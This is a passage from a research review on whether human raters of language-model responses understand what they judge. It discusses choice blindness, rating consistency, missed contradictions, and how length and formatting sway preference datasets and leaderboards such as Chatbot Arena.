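Glenberg and colleagues ran two unpublished pilot experiments that offer a closer comparison, because readers were not told to search for contradictions. Readers rated their understanding of three marked passages in a 1,600-word introduction to a problem in perception. The last passage contradicted something that followed from the earlier text. In the first pilot, 92% of the 24 readers were fairly or very certain that they understood it. In the second, the experimenters made it easier to admit confusion by explaining that some versions of the text were hard to understand, and asked readers to judge each passage in relation to what came before. This time 95% were confident. In interviews afterwards, nobody mentioned having noticed the contradiction and kept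 quiet about it.

Nobody in the second pilot reported the contradiction, while students who searched in the main experiment found about 65% of them. The instruction to search probably explains part of the difference. But the pilots also used a much longer text, and the contradiction was with a conclusion that readers had to draw, whereas the main experiment put two openly contradictory sentences side by side at the end. Readers in the pilots might have missed the contradiction even if they had searched for it.

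People who search for a fault should notice it at least as often as people who are only rating the text, because they know what to look for and have nothing else to do. If many searchers miss the fault, raters probably miss it even more often. But if searchers find it, that doesn't show that raters would notice it, since raters aren't looking for it.

However, raters can be influenced by a fault they don't find. Someone who reads about the handball player may find the biography confusing and give it a low score without being able to point to the sentence responsible. Shen and colleagues noticed that many workers who chose the wrong sentence had chosen one next to the intruder, so they had evidently sensed that something was wrong nearby. Comparing the response with a second one might also make a problem easier to notice. Raters do notice very large problems, such as the mismatched responses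 in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

The best way to settle the matter would be to plant contradictions in preference pairs. Researchers would take real pairs, write a contradiction into one response, and randomly assign raters to see either the original or the altered pair. A second group would get the altered responses with instructions to find the fault, for the same pay. Suppose that a response wins 60% of its comparisons in the original version and 45% in the altered one. If a share n of raters notice the contradiction, and everyone who notices it rejects the response, the altered version should win

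0.60 × (1 − n)

of the time. Setting this equal to 0.45 gives n = 25%. If some raters notice the contradiction and choose the response anyway, the true share is higher. If 80% of the searchers found the same contradiction, it would then be clear that most raters either didn't notice something they could have noticed or didn't let it decide their choice. Interviews could help to distinguish the two.

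### Stories made from random paragraphs

Pham and colleagues produced texts that were very likely to contain contradictions, though they did not plant any. They gave language models a story prompt and at least 1,500 random paragraphs from published books, and told them to write a story of about 500 words with 90% of the text copied word for word from those paragraphs. The models could then edit the story up to three times to remove contradictions. The researchers called the results Frankentexts. In one, an alien disguised as a baby mentions surgery on its home planet and then says that not even the gods know where it comes from.

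Three readers hired through Upwork, a website for freelance work, judged 30 of these stories one at a time. The form asked whether each story was coherent and listed possible problems to tick. The readers called the stories coherent in 71% of their judgments, though with so few stories the true figure could plausibly be between 53% and 85%. Their comments show that they read for meaning. One called a plot "nonsensical", and another wondered whether a story consisted of "random bits and pieces from elsewhere", as it did. But the form had asked about coherence, so these comments don't show that the readers would have objected without being asked.

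In a second test, three readers compared 20 Frankentexts with ordinary stories that the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written for the same prompts. This time the readers rated plot, creativity, development, language and overall interest, but not coherence. The Frankentexts averaged higher on all five, leading by 0.65 points on a seven-point scale for language and 0.53 for overall interest. The other three differences were small enough to be due to chance, including the one for plot, which incoherence should harm most.

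These readers were not careless. They earned $7.50 per pair, compared with 30 cents in the study by de Langis and colleagues, and they agreed with one another far more, with an alpha of 0.73 for overall interest against 0.25 for the choices in PreferRead. Most likely, they weighed coherence against other qualities. Most of the Frankentexts were probably coherent enough to follow, and readers praised their vivid descriptions and dry humour. In a story about a homicidal baby, a strange turn can even add to the appeal. But in at least one pair, the readers preferred the ordinary story because the Frankentext was incoherent.

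The same result would be more worrying for a medical answer or a contract summary, where a contradiction can't add to the appeal as it can in fiction. Fiction is therefore a poor guide to how much incoherence raters would tolerate in other kinds of text. But the result shows that a careful reader's preference for a text is not evidence that the text is coherent, unless the researchers also asked about coherence.

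Pham and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to score the stories automatically. GPT-5's Frankentexts got the highest quality marks from Claude Sonnet 4, which graded plot, creativity, development and language, but GPT-4.1 rated only 42% of them coherent. The researchers also tested WQRM, a reward model for writing quality, on random, unconnected fragments of human prose. It gave the fragments an average of 8.49, higher than any of the real stories, and they left WQRM out of their main results.

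## Whether raters notice when their recorded choice is reversed

The readers who preferred Frankentexts could say what they liked about them. Comments like theirs can show what a rater understood and weighed, but only if the rater remembers the choice and gives the real reasons for it. Psychologists can test this by secretly reversing a person's choice and asking them to justify the reversed version. They call it choice blindness when the person doesn't notice the reversal.

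*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method with photographs of women's faces. An experimenter held up two photographs, and participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

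The 120 participants pointed out the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. When Johansson and colleagues counted every other sign of detection, including remarks in an interview afterwards, the share rose to no more than 26%. Participants noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Participants who didn't object gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some praised features that only the face they had rejected had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as saying the woman was smiling when the picture they now held showed a solemn one. Independent judges found explanations of switched choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as those of unswitched ones. A sincere and specific explanation is therefore weak evidence that it gives the real reason for a person's choice.

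### Reversed choices in a preference-rating task

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to preference ratings. Fifty people on Prolific each judged 20 pairs of short responses (50 to 500 characters) from Bai and colleagues' Anthropic dataset. They saw the prompt with both responses side by side and chose the better one. For half of the pairs, a new page appeared 0.8 seconds later with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and raters had to write why they had chosen it. On four of these ten pages, the response was the one they had rejected. The page had no label A or B and didn't show the other response, so raters could notice the switch only if they remembered what they had chosen.

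Wu counted a switch as detected only if the rater wrote that the response shown was not the one they had selected; complaints about its quality did not count. Raters detected 18 of the 200 switches, or 9%. All 18 detections came from 11 raters, who caught 41% of the switches they saw. The other 39 raters never objected.

The paper's 95% confidence interval for the objection rate is about 6% to 14%. It treats the 200 switches as independent, but each rater saw four, and Johansson and colleagues warn that people who catch one switch start watching for others. Accounting for this grouping widens the interval to at most about 3% to 15%. The sample is therefore large enough to establish that objections were rare in this task, but 18 objections from 11 people are too few to show which raters object or on which pairs.

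Wu then used language models to sort the justifications by whether their content matched the response the rater had chosen or the one on the page:

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the switch | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the response the rater chose | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus's aims that only the chosen response contained |
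| Fits the response on the page | 42 | 21% | Praises a list of steps that only the rejected response contained |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one case from the third row, the prompt asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The rater chose a response that connected the name with Venus, which shines brightly in the morning. The page then displayed the other response, which only said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised this as "specific and accurate information", although the sun is not in the night sky. The rater had evidently read the displayed response, since the justification repeats part of it, but didn't object that it failed to explain the name.

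More often, the justification matched the rater's real choice. This was true of 69 (62%) of the 111 justifications that matched one response in particular. Those raters had taken in something specific about the response they preferred and could still describe it with a different one in front of them, so their failure to object is poor evidence that they hadn't understood what they chose. However, two responses to the same prompt often overlap, so some of the matches may be accidental. Wu also acknowledges that the sorting of justifications would be more trustworthy if people had validated it.

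### Whether silence means not noticing

Raters who don't mention a switch may not have noticed it, perhaps because they wrote their justification from memory without reading the page, or because they read it but had forgotten which response they chose. Or they may have noticed and decided not to object. Paid raters gain nothing by objecting, and since the switched response is shown as their own selection, they could easily conclude that they had misclicked.

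Some raters apparently noticed the switch but said nothing at the time, since nine of those who never objected described it in a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Together with the 11 who had objected, 20 raters (40%) showed some awareness of the switch. But even these 20 had not objected to most of their switches.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested directly whether people notice more than they report. Forty-one participants chose the more beautiful of two photographs in 30 rounds, and in eight of these the computer showed them the wrong photograph as their choice. They had five seconds to look at it before explaining their decision. Participants reported 56% of the switches at once. Afterwards the experimenters revealed the trick, showed participants all the pairs and asked which ones had been switched. Participants picked out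 83% of the switches they hadn't reported, and they rarely picked an unswitched pair.

Nine of the ten participants who had reported nothing during the experiment later said they thought the wrong photographs were part of it. Participants who had reported only some of the switches often said they had suspected a computer error or thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant reacted to the first two switches with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for the choice anyway.

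Participants who identify a switch later may not have noticed it at the time. If they remember the photograph they explained, seeing it beside the other one may lead them to work out that they could never have chosen it. Grassi and colleagues therefore also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened more for switched photographs than for unswitched ones, even when participants didn't report the switch. Pupils can probably react without the person being fully aware that something is wrong, but the measurements and the later answers together make it likely that many participants who didn't report the switch had noticed it.

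The share of people who seem blind to a switch depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents detected around 10% of the switches immediately but more than half when the experimenters asked afterwards. The rule for counting immediate reports matters too. Grassi and colleagues also counted an explanation as a report if it referred clearly to the original choice. Counting all 69 justifications in Wu's experiment that fitted the rater's real choice would raise its detection rate from 9% to 43.5%. That is an upper limit, because some of the references were probably not clear enough to count under Grassi's rule.

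Raters probably miss more switches in text than participants miss in photographs, because a photograph can be checked at a glance, whereas a response has to be read. Many of Wu's raters may also have had only weak preferences. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A rater who finds two responses about equally good has no strong reason to remember which one they picked. In experiments on moral attitudes that Wu cites, where people presumably cared more, participants immediately detected between a third and a half of the switches.

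Wu argues that it doesn't matter for RLHF whether silent raters notice a switch, since rating platforms record only the choice. But in ordinary rating, platforms record the rater's original choice, and nobody reverses it. A rater who compares two responses carefully, picks the better one and then overlooks a switch has still supplied a good rating. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed choices, but the 91% of switches that drew no objection is not an estimate of how many real ratings are wrong.

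The experiment is more informative about raters' explanations than about their choices. Some raters can justify a response they rejected moments earlier, so a plausible justification doesn't show that the rater based the rating on understanding. Wu notes that asking for a justification may also have changed the result, either by making raters engage more with the text or by pressing them to write something regardless of what they thought.

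Researchers could separate noticing a switch from objecting to it by asking "Is this the response you chose?" before asking for reasons, on both switched and unswitched pages. Raters who noticed a switch but were too polite to object could then answer no, and answers on the unswitched pages would show how often raters doubt their real choices. Researchers could also use pairs in which one response contains a contradiction. Raters who rejected that response because of the contradiction should recognize it when it is presented as their choice.

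### Asking an equivalent question again

Researchers can also test whether a preference is stable without deceiving anyone, by asking the same question twice or asking it in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues use such tests to sort ratings into four types. They applied them to PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored the responses of language models, and found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale:

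| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
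| Measurement artifact | A misreading, or confusion about the task or the scale | A response that repeated the prompt word for word, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though it may still be unsettled | A response agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, collect constructed preferences with better-designed questions, and fix the task where it produces artifacts. They would use genuine preferences as they are.

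The counts don't show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at cases where the scores differed. The sorting also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but they had already decided that nobody could have a real preference about small talk. A rater might give a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, and 50 on another day because nothing about it is special. From that change in how the rater uses the scale, we could infer little about whether they had read the greeting.

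Ghafouri and colleagues also give broader rates of inconsistency for PRISM, but these are harder to interpret. In their main count, raters gave conflicting scores to 136 of 683 pairs of items with matching or nearly matching prompts. In 70 of those 136 pairs, the prompts were identical but the responses differed, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

The second dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful they were. The scores show how wording can affect a rating, though they are not preference ratings because there were no responses to compare. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

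The large differences were much more common for technical prompts. They occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to surface wording. But the average scores for the two reactor prompts also differed, at about 80 and 65, while the averages within each of the other pairs were almost the same. On average, raters therefore saw one reactor prompt as more dangerous. Some may have reacted to its mention of ignoring alarms, and others may not have known enough about reactors to see that the two requests were alike.

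### What happened without the inconsistent raters

To find out whether inconsistency affects overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random groups of the same rater's scores

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A ratio far below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means those scores are no more alike than scores picked at random. The average ratio across raters was below 1.

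The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the amount by which filtering out the less consistent half shifts the mean, but the shift is smaller. If the halves supplied equally many scores, filtering would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm was above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. In their main results, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters can change the outcome when panels are small, as they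 often are in RLHF.

However, the ratio is a doubtful measure of unreliable judgment. Suppose five prompts on one theme become steadily more dangerous. One rater scores all of them 100, so the variance is 0 and so is the ratio. Another scores them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100, which gives a variance of 450. If random groups of this rater's scores have an average variance of 900, the ratio is 0.5. The second rater counts as less consistent despite putting the prompts in the right order. Strict raters also give many scores at the top of the scale, which leaves them less room to vary and could account for part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing raters with high ratios would produce better reward models.

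### Stability and comprehension

Unstable ratings can come from raters who understand everything they read. The response about Kanye West was neutral, and a person may approve of its balance on one day and find it evasive on another. Neither view involves a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that choosing A over B 75% of the time can express a real but weak preference that is reasonable to use in training. If such a rater judges the pair twice and the two choices are independent, the chance that they match is

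0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

A perfectly attentive rater with a weak preference would contradict themselves in 37.5% of repeated comparisons. Inattention probably also explains some inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

Stable ratings don't prove comprehension either. A rater who always picks the longer response will make the same choice every time they see a pair, so they will pass any test based on repetition without reading either response. Changing the wording exposes such a rater only if it changes which response is longer. In the bus question, a rater who likes a friendly tone will keep choosing the answer with the wrong times until a researcher rewrites both answers in the same tone. Repetition also can't expose raters who interpret "helpful" in their own way, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews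 or comparisons between groups of raters to find such differences.

They are mostly concerned with contested or value-laden judgments, such as whether a response is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive. They concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, which limits how far the PluriHarms results apply to ordinary comparisons of helpfulness.

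The concession also suggests that instability is better evidence of poor comprehension when a response has an obvious defect, since conflicting values are then an unlikely explanation. The rater who gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the question had probably not read it properly one of those times. Another rater gave 91 and 50 to a response that repeated the user's remark that someone was "confused and befuddled", though this rater may have taken the repetition for agreement. A consistency test would not have detected a problem if the rater had given 91 both times.

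## How length, formatting and coherence affect ratings

Researchers can detect a habit of picking the longer response, which consistency tests can't reveal, by checking which features of the responses go with high scores across thousands of ratings. PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for contradictory scores, suits this analysis because its raters scored several responses to the same prompt.

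### Comparing responses to the same prompt

PRISM, which dates from late 2023, recruited crowdworkers from many countries and first asked them how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Each rater then held up to seven conversations, some on any topic they liked and others about their values or a controversial issue. Up to four language models responded to the rater's opening message, and the rater scored every response from 1 to 100. After the conversation, the rater went back to the response to the opening message that they had scored highest and rated how factual, helpful or creative it was, and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

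*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these opening responses, written by 21 models and scored by 1,396 raters. PRISM capped the length of responses, and the median was only 57 words. Even so, the highest and lowest scores in the median conversation were 52 points apart.

Simply comparing the scores of long and short responses would be misleading. Some models write more than others and may also be better, some raters give high scores to everything, and some prompts call for longer responses. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a regression, which treats each score as a sum:

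score = conversation + model + position on screen + (weight × feature, summed over 12 features) + remainder

The conversation term is the same for all responses to one message, so it accounts for the rater's generosity and the difficulty of the prompt. The model term accounts for how well a model's responses usually score. The weight on length therefore reflects whether a response that was longer than the others to the same message also scored higher than expected for its model.

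A program computed the 12 features from the text. For length, it took the logarithm of the word count, so going from 40 to 80 words counts as much as going from 80 to 160. For relevance, it used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and compared the response with the prompt. Chen and colleagues then put all the features on one scale, where a unit is one standard deviation of the differences within conversations. The results for six of the features were:

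| Feature | What the program measured | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of three kinds of defect | +1.58 |
| Caution | Phrases about risk, safety or professional advice | +0.05 |
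| Refusal | Phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot provide" | −2.14 |

The standard errors are between 0.16 and 0.31, so every weight except the one on caution is clearly different from zero.

Two responses that differ only by one standard deviation in length should score 5.56 points apart on average. This is a modest difference, since the best and worst responses in a conversation are usually about 50 points apart. The model and position terms alone accounted for 19.5% of the variance in scores within conversations, and adding the 12 features raised this to 25.6%. Almost three-quarters of the variance therefore comes from other sources, which could include the quality of the argument or the rater's mood.

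Later in each conversation, raters compared two responses from the same model. Length still helped, by 1.84 points, and so did relevance and coherence. But when Chen and colleagues used the weights from the opening responses to predict which response a rater would prefer, they were right only 54.8% of the time. Two responses from one model tend to be similar, so there is less difference between them for these features to explain.

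### Why the weights do not rank length above coherence

The weight on length is three and a half times the weight on coherence, but the figures don't show that raters care more about how long a response is than about whether it makes sense.

Chen and colleagues had planned to use a standard readability formula. Before looking at any ratings, they read some of the responses, saw that many were visibly broken, and decided to count three kinds of defects instead. Their program marked a response as truncated if it didn't end with closing punctuation, which happened in 12.9% of cases because the response had reached the length limit. It marked a response as inventing the next turn of the dialogue if a line began with a speaker's label, such as "User" or "Human" (1.3%), and as repetitive if more than 10% of its three-word sequences were repeats (1.8%).

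These defects are easy to count, but they have little to do with whether the statements in a text fit together. The passage about the shop that closes at six and therefore stays open until nine would get a perfect coherence score, and so would a response with a complete, well-punctuated sentence about mayonnaise being a weapon. A sensible response cut off a few words early by the length limit would score worse than either. The weight of 1.58 mostly reflects how raters reacted to truncation, which anyone can see without following the argument, so it provides almost no evidence about whether raters notice contradictions.

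Each feature's weight also depends on how often the feature varies. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is gibberish and that gibberish always lowers a response's score by 60 points. A feature that is 1 for gibberish and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so its weight would be less than 2 points per standard deviation. It would look no more important than lists and headings, even though raters hate gibberish and nearly always notice it.

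A similar calculation for the real defects changes the picture considerably. If they occurred independently of one another at the published rates, the number of defects would have a standard deviation of about 0.32 within conversations. One whole defect would then cost

1.58 / 0.32 ≈ 5 points

This is about the same as the effect of one standard deviation of length. The estimate is rough because truncated responses may cluster in certain conversations, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of units.

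Longer responses also often contain more information. The median response is 57 words, so there is often something worth adding. If someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, a 25-word response may tell them to use cold water, while a 60-word one also warns them that some stain removers damage wool. A rater who reads both and gives the longer one a higher score has understood them. The regression doesn't measure whether the additional words were useful, so the weight on length combines the value of extra information with any liking for length itself.

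Raters also rewarded length more in some conversations than in others. The weight on length was 1.38 points higher for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. People who ask long questions or ask about contested issues may well need longer responses. This pattern is easier to explain if raters were at least partly judging whether the length was appropriate, although people who write long prompts may simply enjoy long texts.

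### Whether longer responses seem more factual

Raters perceived longer responses as more factual. Chen and colleagues tested how the features of each rater's favourite response, measured relative to its rivals, related to the rater's judgment of its qualities. When the response was one standard deviation longer relative to its rivals, raters judged it 0.09 standard deviations more factual. The figure was 0.16 when the researchers used the response's own length instead. Of the 12 features, length had the strongest association with perceived factuality on both measures. The density of numbers and names, which was meant to capture factual content, had almost no association with it.

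Raters may have used length as a shortcut, assuming that someone with more to say knows more, instead of understanding or weighing the content. However, the statement they rated combined "factual and informative" in one item, and a longer response can be more informative without being more accurate. A careful reader of the wool jumper response would be right to score it higher on that item. Chen and colleagues didn't have anyone check the facts, so we can't tell from the association whether raters overestimated the accuracy of long responses. Raters also judged these qualities only after the whole conversation and only for a response they already liked, so a good overall impression could have raised all the scores together.

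### Whether raters reward what they care about

If raters weigh what they have understood, those who care more about factuality should reward it more. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting the weight on each text feature vary with how important the rater said the matching quality was. For example, they checked whether people who cared more about creativity gave more points for a varied vocabulary.

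Raters who considered a quality more important mostly didn't give more weight to the corresponding feature of a response. Averaged over seven qualities, each additional standard deviation of importance was associated with 0.09 more rating points per standard deviation of the feature (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). The clearest exception was helpfulness, where raters who considered it more important gave more weight to a response's similarity to the prompt.

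But the features may be the problem. Vocabulary is a poor measure of creativity and was barely related to the raters' own judgments of it. Chen and colleagues therefore also described each model by how other raters had perceived its chosen responses. Raters who put more emphasis on a quality gave higher scores to models that others considered strong in it, with an average effect of 0.93 points. When the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, the average fell to −0.06. So raters' priorities were related to their scores, but through qualities that word counts can't measure.

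Raters' written comments were a better guide to how much they rewarded length. Chen and colleagues identified 24% of raters who asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses and 7% who asked at least once for shorter ones. These are probably underestimates, since the program missed many indirect requests. Raters who had asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. At least part of the effect of length therefore comes from a preference that raters are aware of and will state, which makes the effect harder to dismiss as an unconscious bias.

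Raters' stated reasons for their choices were much less useful for this purpose. These reasons closely matched how raters judged a response's qualities but had little connection with its measured features, including length. A rater who says they chose a response because it was informative may indeed have found it informative, but checking whether length produced that impression requires examining the response itself.

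### Style control on a public leaderboard

Rankings have the same problem as individual scores. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena) is a website where people enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into a ranking. In August 2024 it introduced style control, which adjusts the ranking for length and formatting. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, describes the method.

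The adjustment adds a term for style to the difference in the models' scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B + weight × style difference)

For length, the style difference starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and LMSYS then rescaled it so that the weights for different features could be compared. Length is in tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. A response of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500, and the formula gives 0.02, but 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33.

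The regression can separate the models' scores from the weight on length because the same models are compared many times. If a model wins more often when its response is unusually long, the regression attributes part of its success to length. LMSYS also added the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the regression.

In LMSYS's regression, length had a weight of 0.249, while the three formatting features had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. For two equally strong models, one extra unit of length raises the chance of winning from 50% to σ(0.249), or about 56%. One extra unit of lists raises it to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Responses with many lists tend to be long, so leaving length out of an analysis will exaggerate the effect of formatting.

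With style control, Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS presented the adjustment as a first step towards separating style from substance, but the adjusted ranking still isn't a ranking by substance. LMSYS points out that when a model spells out its reasoning, the response becomes both longer and better. Style control then removes some of the credit the response deserves. Refusals create a similar difficulty, since they are usually short and people dislike them. Chen and colleagues included refusal language in their regression, but the original style control did not.

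Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking with newer models. Scale AI, which sells training data to model developers, occasionally asked users of its chat application to compare two responses. A response 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. These are very large differences in length, and the win rates aren't adjusted for which models wrote the responses.

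Two other results from Showdown are harder to attribute to better content. o3 and o4-mini often responded in plain text, and they tended to rank low. After Scale AI controlled only for formatting, o3 rose from 9th to 5th. Scale AI also found that people preferred responses that took longer to load, even after adjusting for the models' overall strength. It suspects that people associated a longer wait with more thorough work. If so, something outside the text influenced their preferences. But a model may also take longer when it works harder on a particular question, and Scale AI acknowledges that factors it didn't measure could explain the result.

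### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it dropped to fifth with style control switched on. Meta had called this version an "experimental chat version", and it was not the one the public could download.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also released more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons, tightened its rules and added the standard version of Maverick to the site. The Decoder reported that the released responses were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, and that the standard version ranked 32nd a few days later.

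These positions suggest that length and formatting explain only part of the entry's success. If they explained all of it, style control should have moved the experimental version close to the standard one, but the experimental version fell only three places. The comparison is imprecise because neighbouring models often had almost the same score. Still, the experimental version probably had some other advantage, such as a friendlier tone or content that people found more useful.

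Later that month, LMArena examined tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* It used a language model to sort responses into five categories, from very negative to very positive, and added these and the number of emojis to the regression. The Maverick entry dropped in the ranking when LMArena controlled for style and tone together. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.0285, a neutral tone −0.0258 and emojis −0.0039, all small next to length at 0.2381. The emojis themselves probably contributed very little to the entry's popularity.

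Tone can also be part of what a user asked for. Very negative responses beat neutral ones in 54% of comparisons, which Arena suggests is because people sometimes ask a model to insult them for fun. A user who asks for an insult and votes for the ruder response has understood it well enough to judge whether it fits the request.

The case is therefore strong evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes, but weak evidence about why people voted as they did. LMArena published the prompts, responses and votes, but these don't show how much of each response a rater read. A rater could have read both responses carefully and preferred the livelier one.

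### When longer responses do not win

Not every large dataset shows a preference for length. Prolific, whose website de Langis and colleagues and Wu used to recruit raters, runs its own comparison of language models. People in Britain and the United States talk to two unnamed models and then compare them. By June 2026, 23,707 people had cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, the more verbose model won slightly less often, and its odds of winning fell by 4% for each standard deviation of verbosity, after adjusting for the models' strength.

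| Ratings | Measure of length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 2023 | Logarithm of the word count | 5.56 points higher per standard deviation |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Relative difference in tokens | Chance of winning rises from 50% to 56% per unit |
| Showdown, 2025 | Difference in tokens | 2,000 tokens longer wins 67% of the time |
| Prolific, to June 2026 | Verbosity score for the conversation | Chance of winning falls from 50% to 49% per standard deviation |

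Prolific's result doesn't necessarily contradict the others. Prolific says a language model scored the surface features, and a model asked about verbosity may count only words that seem unnecessary. Prolific's raters also compared whole conversations, in which long-windedness has more time to become annoying, and one complained about getting "a thesis every time". Newer models may also write so much that more words no longer help, whereas a 57-word response from 2023 often left something out.

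The same analysis found that a side's odds of winning rose by 28% for each standard deviation of "substance", which a language model scored by how well the conversation had achieved the user's goal. Prolific concludes that people reward information rather than word count. That is plausible and fits the PRISM results reasonably well, but it relies on the model's scores, which may themselves be influenced by how a response looks.

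### Why predictions stop at about 66%

Prolific also tried to predict each vote from the conversation, using length, structure, hedging, flattery and a language model's quality scores. The predictions were right about 66% of the time. Adding a language model that read both responses side by side improved accuracy by only about one point, even when the model had access to the rater's earlier reasoning. Prolific then showed a model which responses raters had chosen, asked it to explain the choices, and turned its explanations into new features, such as whether a response committed to a recommendation. Adding these features made the predictions slightly worse when they were scored without knowledge of which response had won.

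Prolific has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells access to human raters and would lose business if a program could predict their choices. But Chen and colleagues, who work at universities, got a similar figure from different data. Their regression ranked pairs of PRISM responses correctly 65.8% of the time, and a more flexible method added 1.1 percentage points. The most useful information about individual raters added only 0.13 points. Accuracy does vary between studies, since the text-only models in Chang and colleagues' eye-tracking study were right only about 55% of the time.

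The agreement between the two larger studies may be a coincidence, because their methods differed. For example, Chen and colleagues' regression included which model had written each response. Prolific argues that the limit probably arises because a single overall impression accounts for 65% of the variance in its raters' scores. This doesn't follow, because explained variance and prediction accuracy are different measures, and a prediction that explains none of the variance is still right 50% of the time.

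The predictions could have failed because raters respond to content that the programs don't measure, such as whether advice suits their situation, or because raters often choose almost at random. Prolific accepts that it can't distinguish these explanations until it has asked the same people to make the same comparisons twice, which it plans to do.

Suppose raters judge each pair twice, are equally unsure about every pair, and pick one particular response 66% of the time. No prediction could be right more often than that, and if their two choices were independent, they would repeat about 55% of them (0.66² + 0.34²). If they are instead certain about 32% of pairs and toss a coin for the rest, the limit on predictions is still 66%, but they repeat 66% of their choices (0.32 + 0.68/2). Any mixture of firm and weak preferences with the same limit gives a repeat rate between 55% and 66%. A rate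 well above 66% would therefore mean that raters have stable reasons that the predictions miss, unless they were simply remembering their earlier choices. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from too few comparisons to settle the matter.

### What observational data cannot settle

All of these analyses look for patterns in responses that models happened to write. Controlling for the model, the prompt and the rater rules out many explanations, but not the possibility that a longer response was better in ways nobody measured. More votes wouldn't resolve this. The datasets also don't record what people read.

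To find out whether length itself affects ratings, researchers would have to vary it deliberately. In 2024 LMSYS said it wanted to run randomized trials on length and formatting. A useful trial would start with real responses and make two longer versions of each. One would add only repetition and filler, and the other would reach the same length by adding relevant, accurate details. Researchers would then randomly assign each rater two of the three versions to compare.

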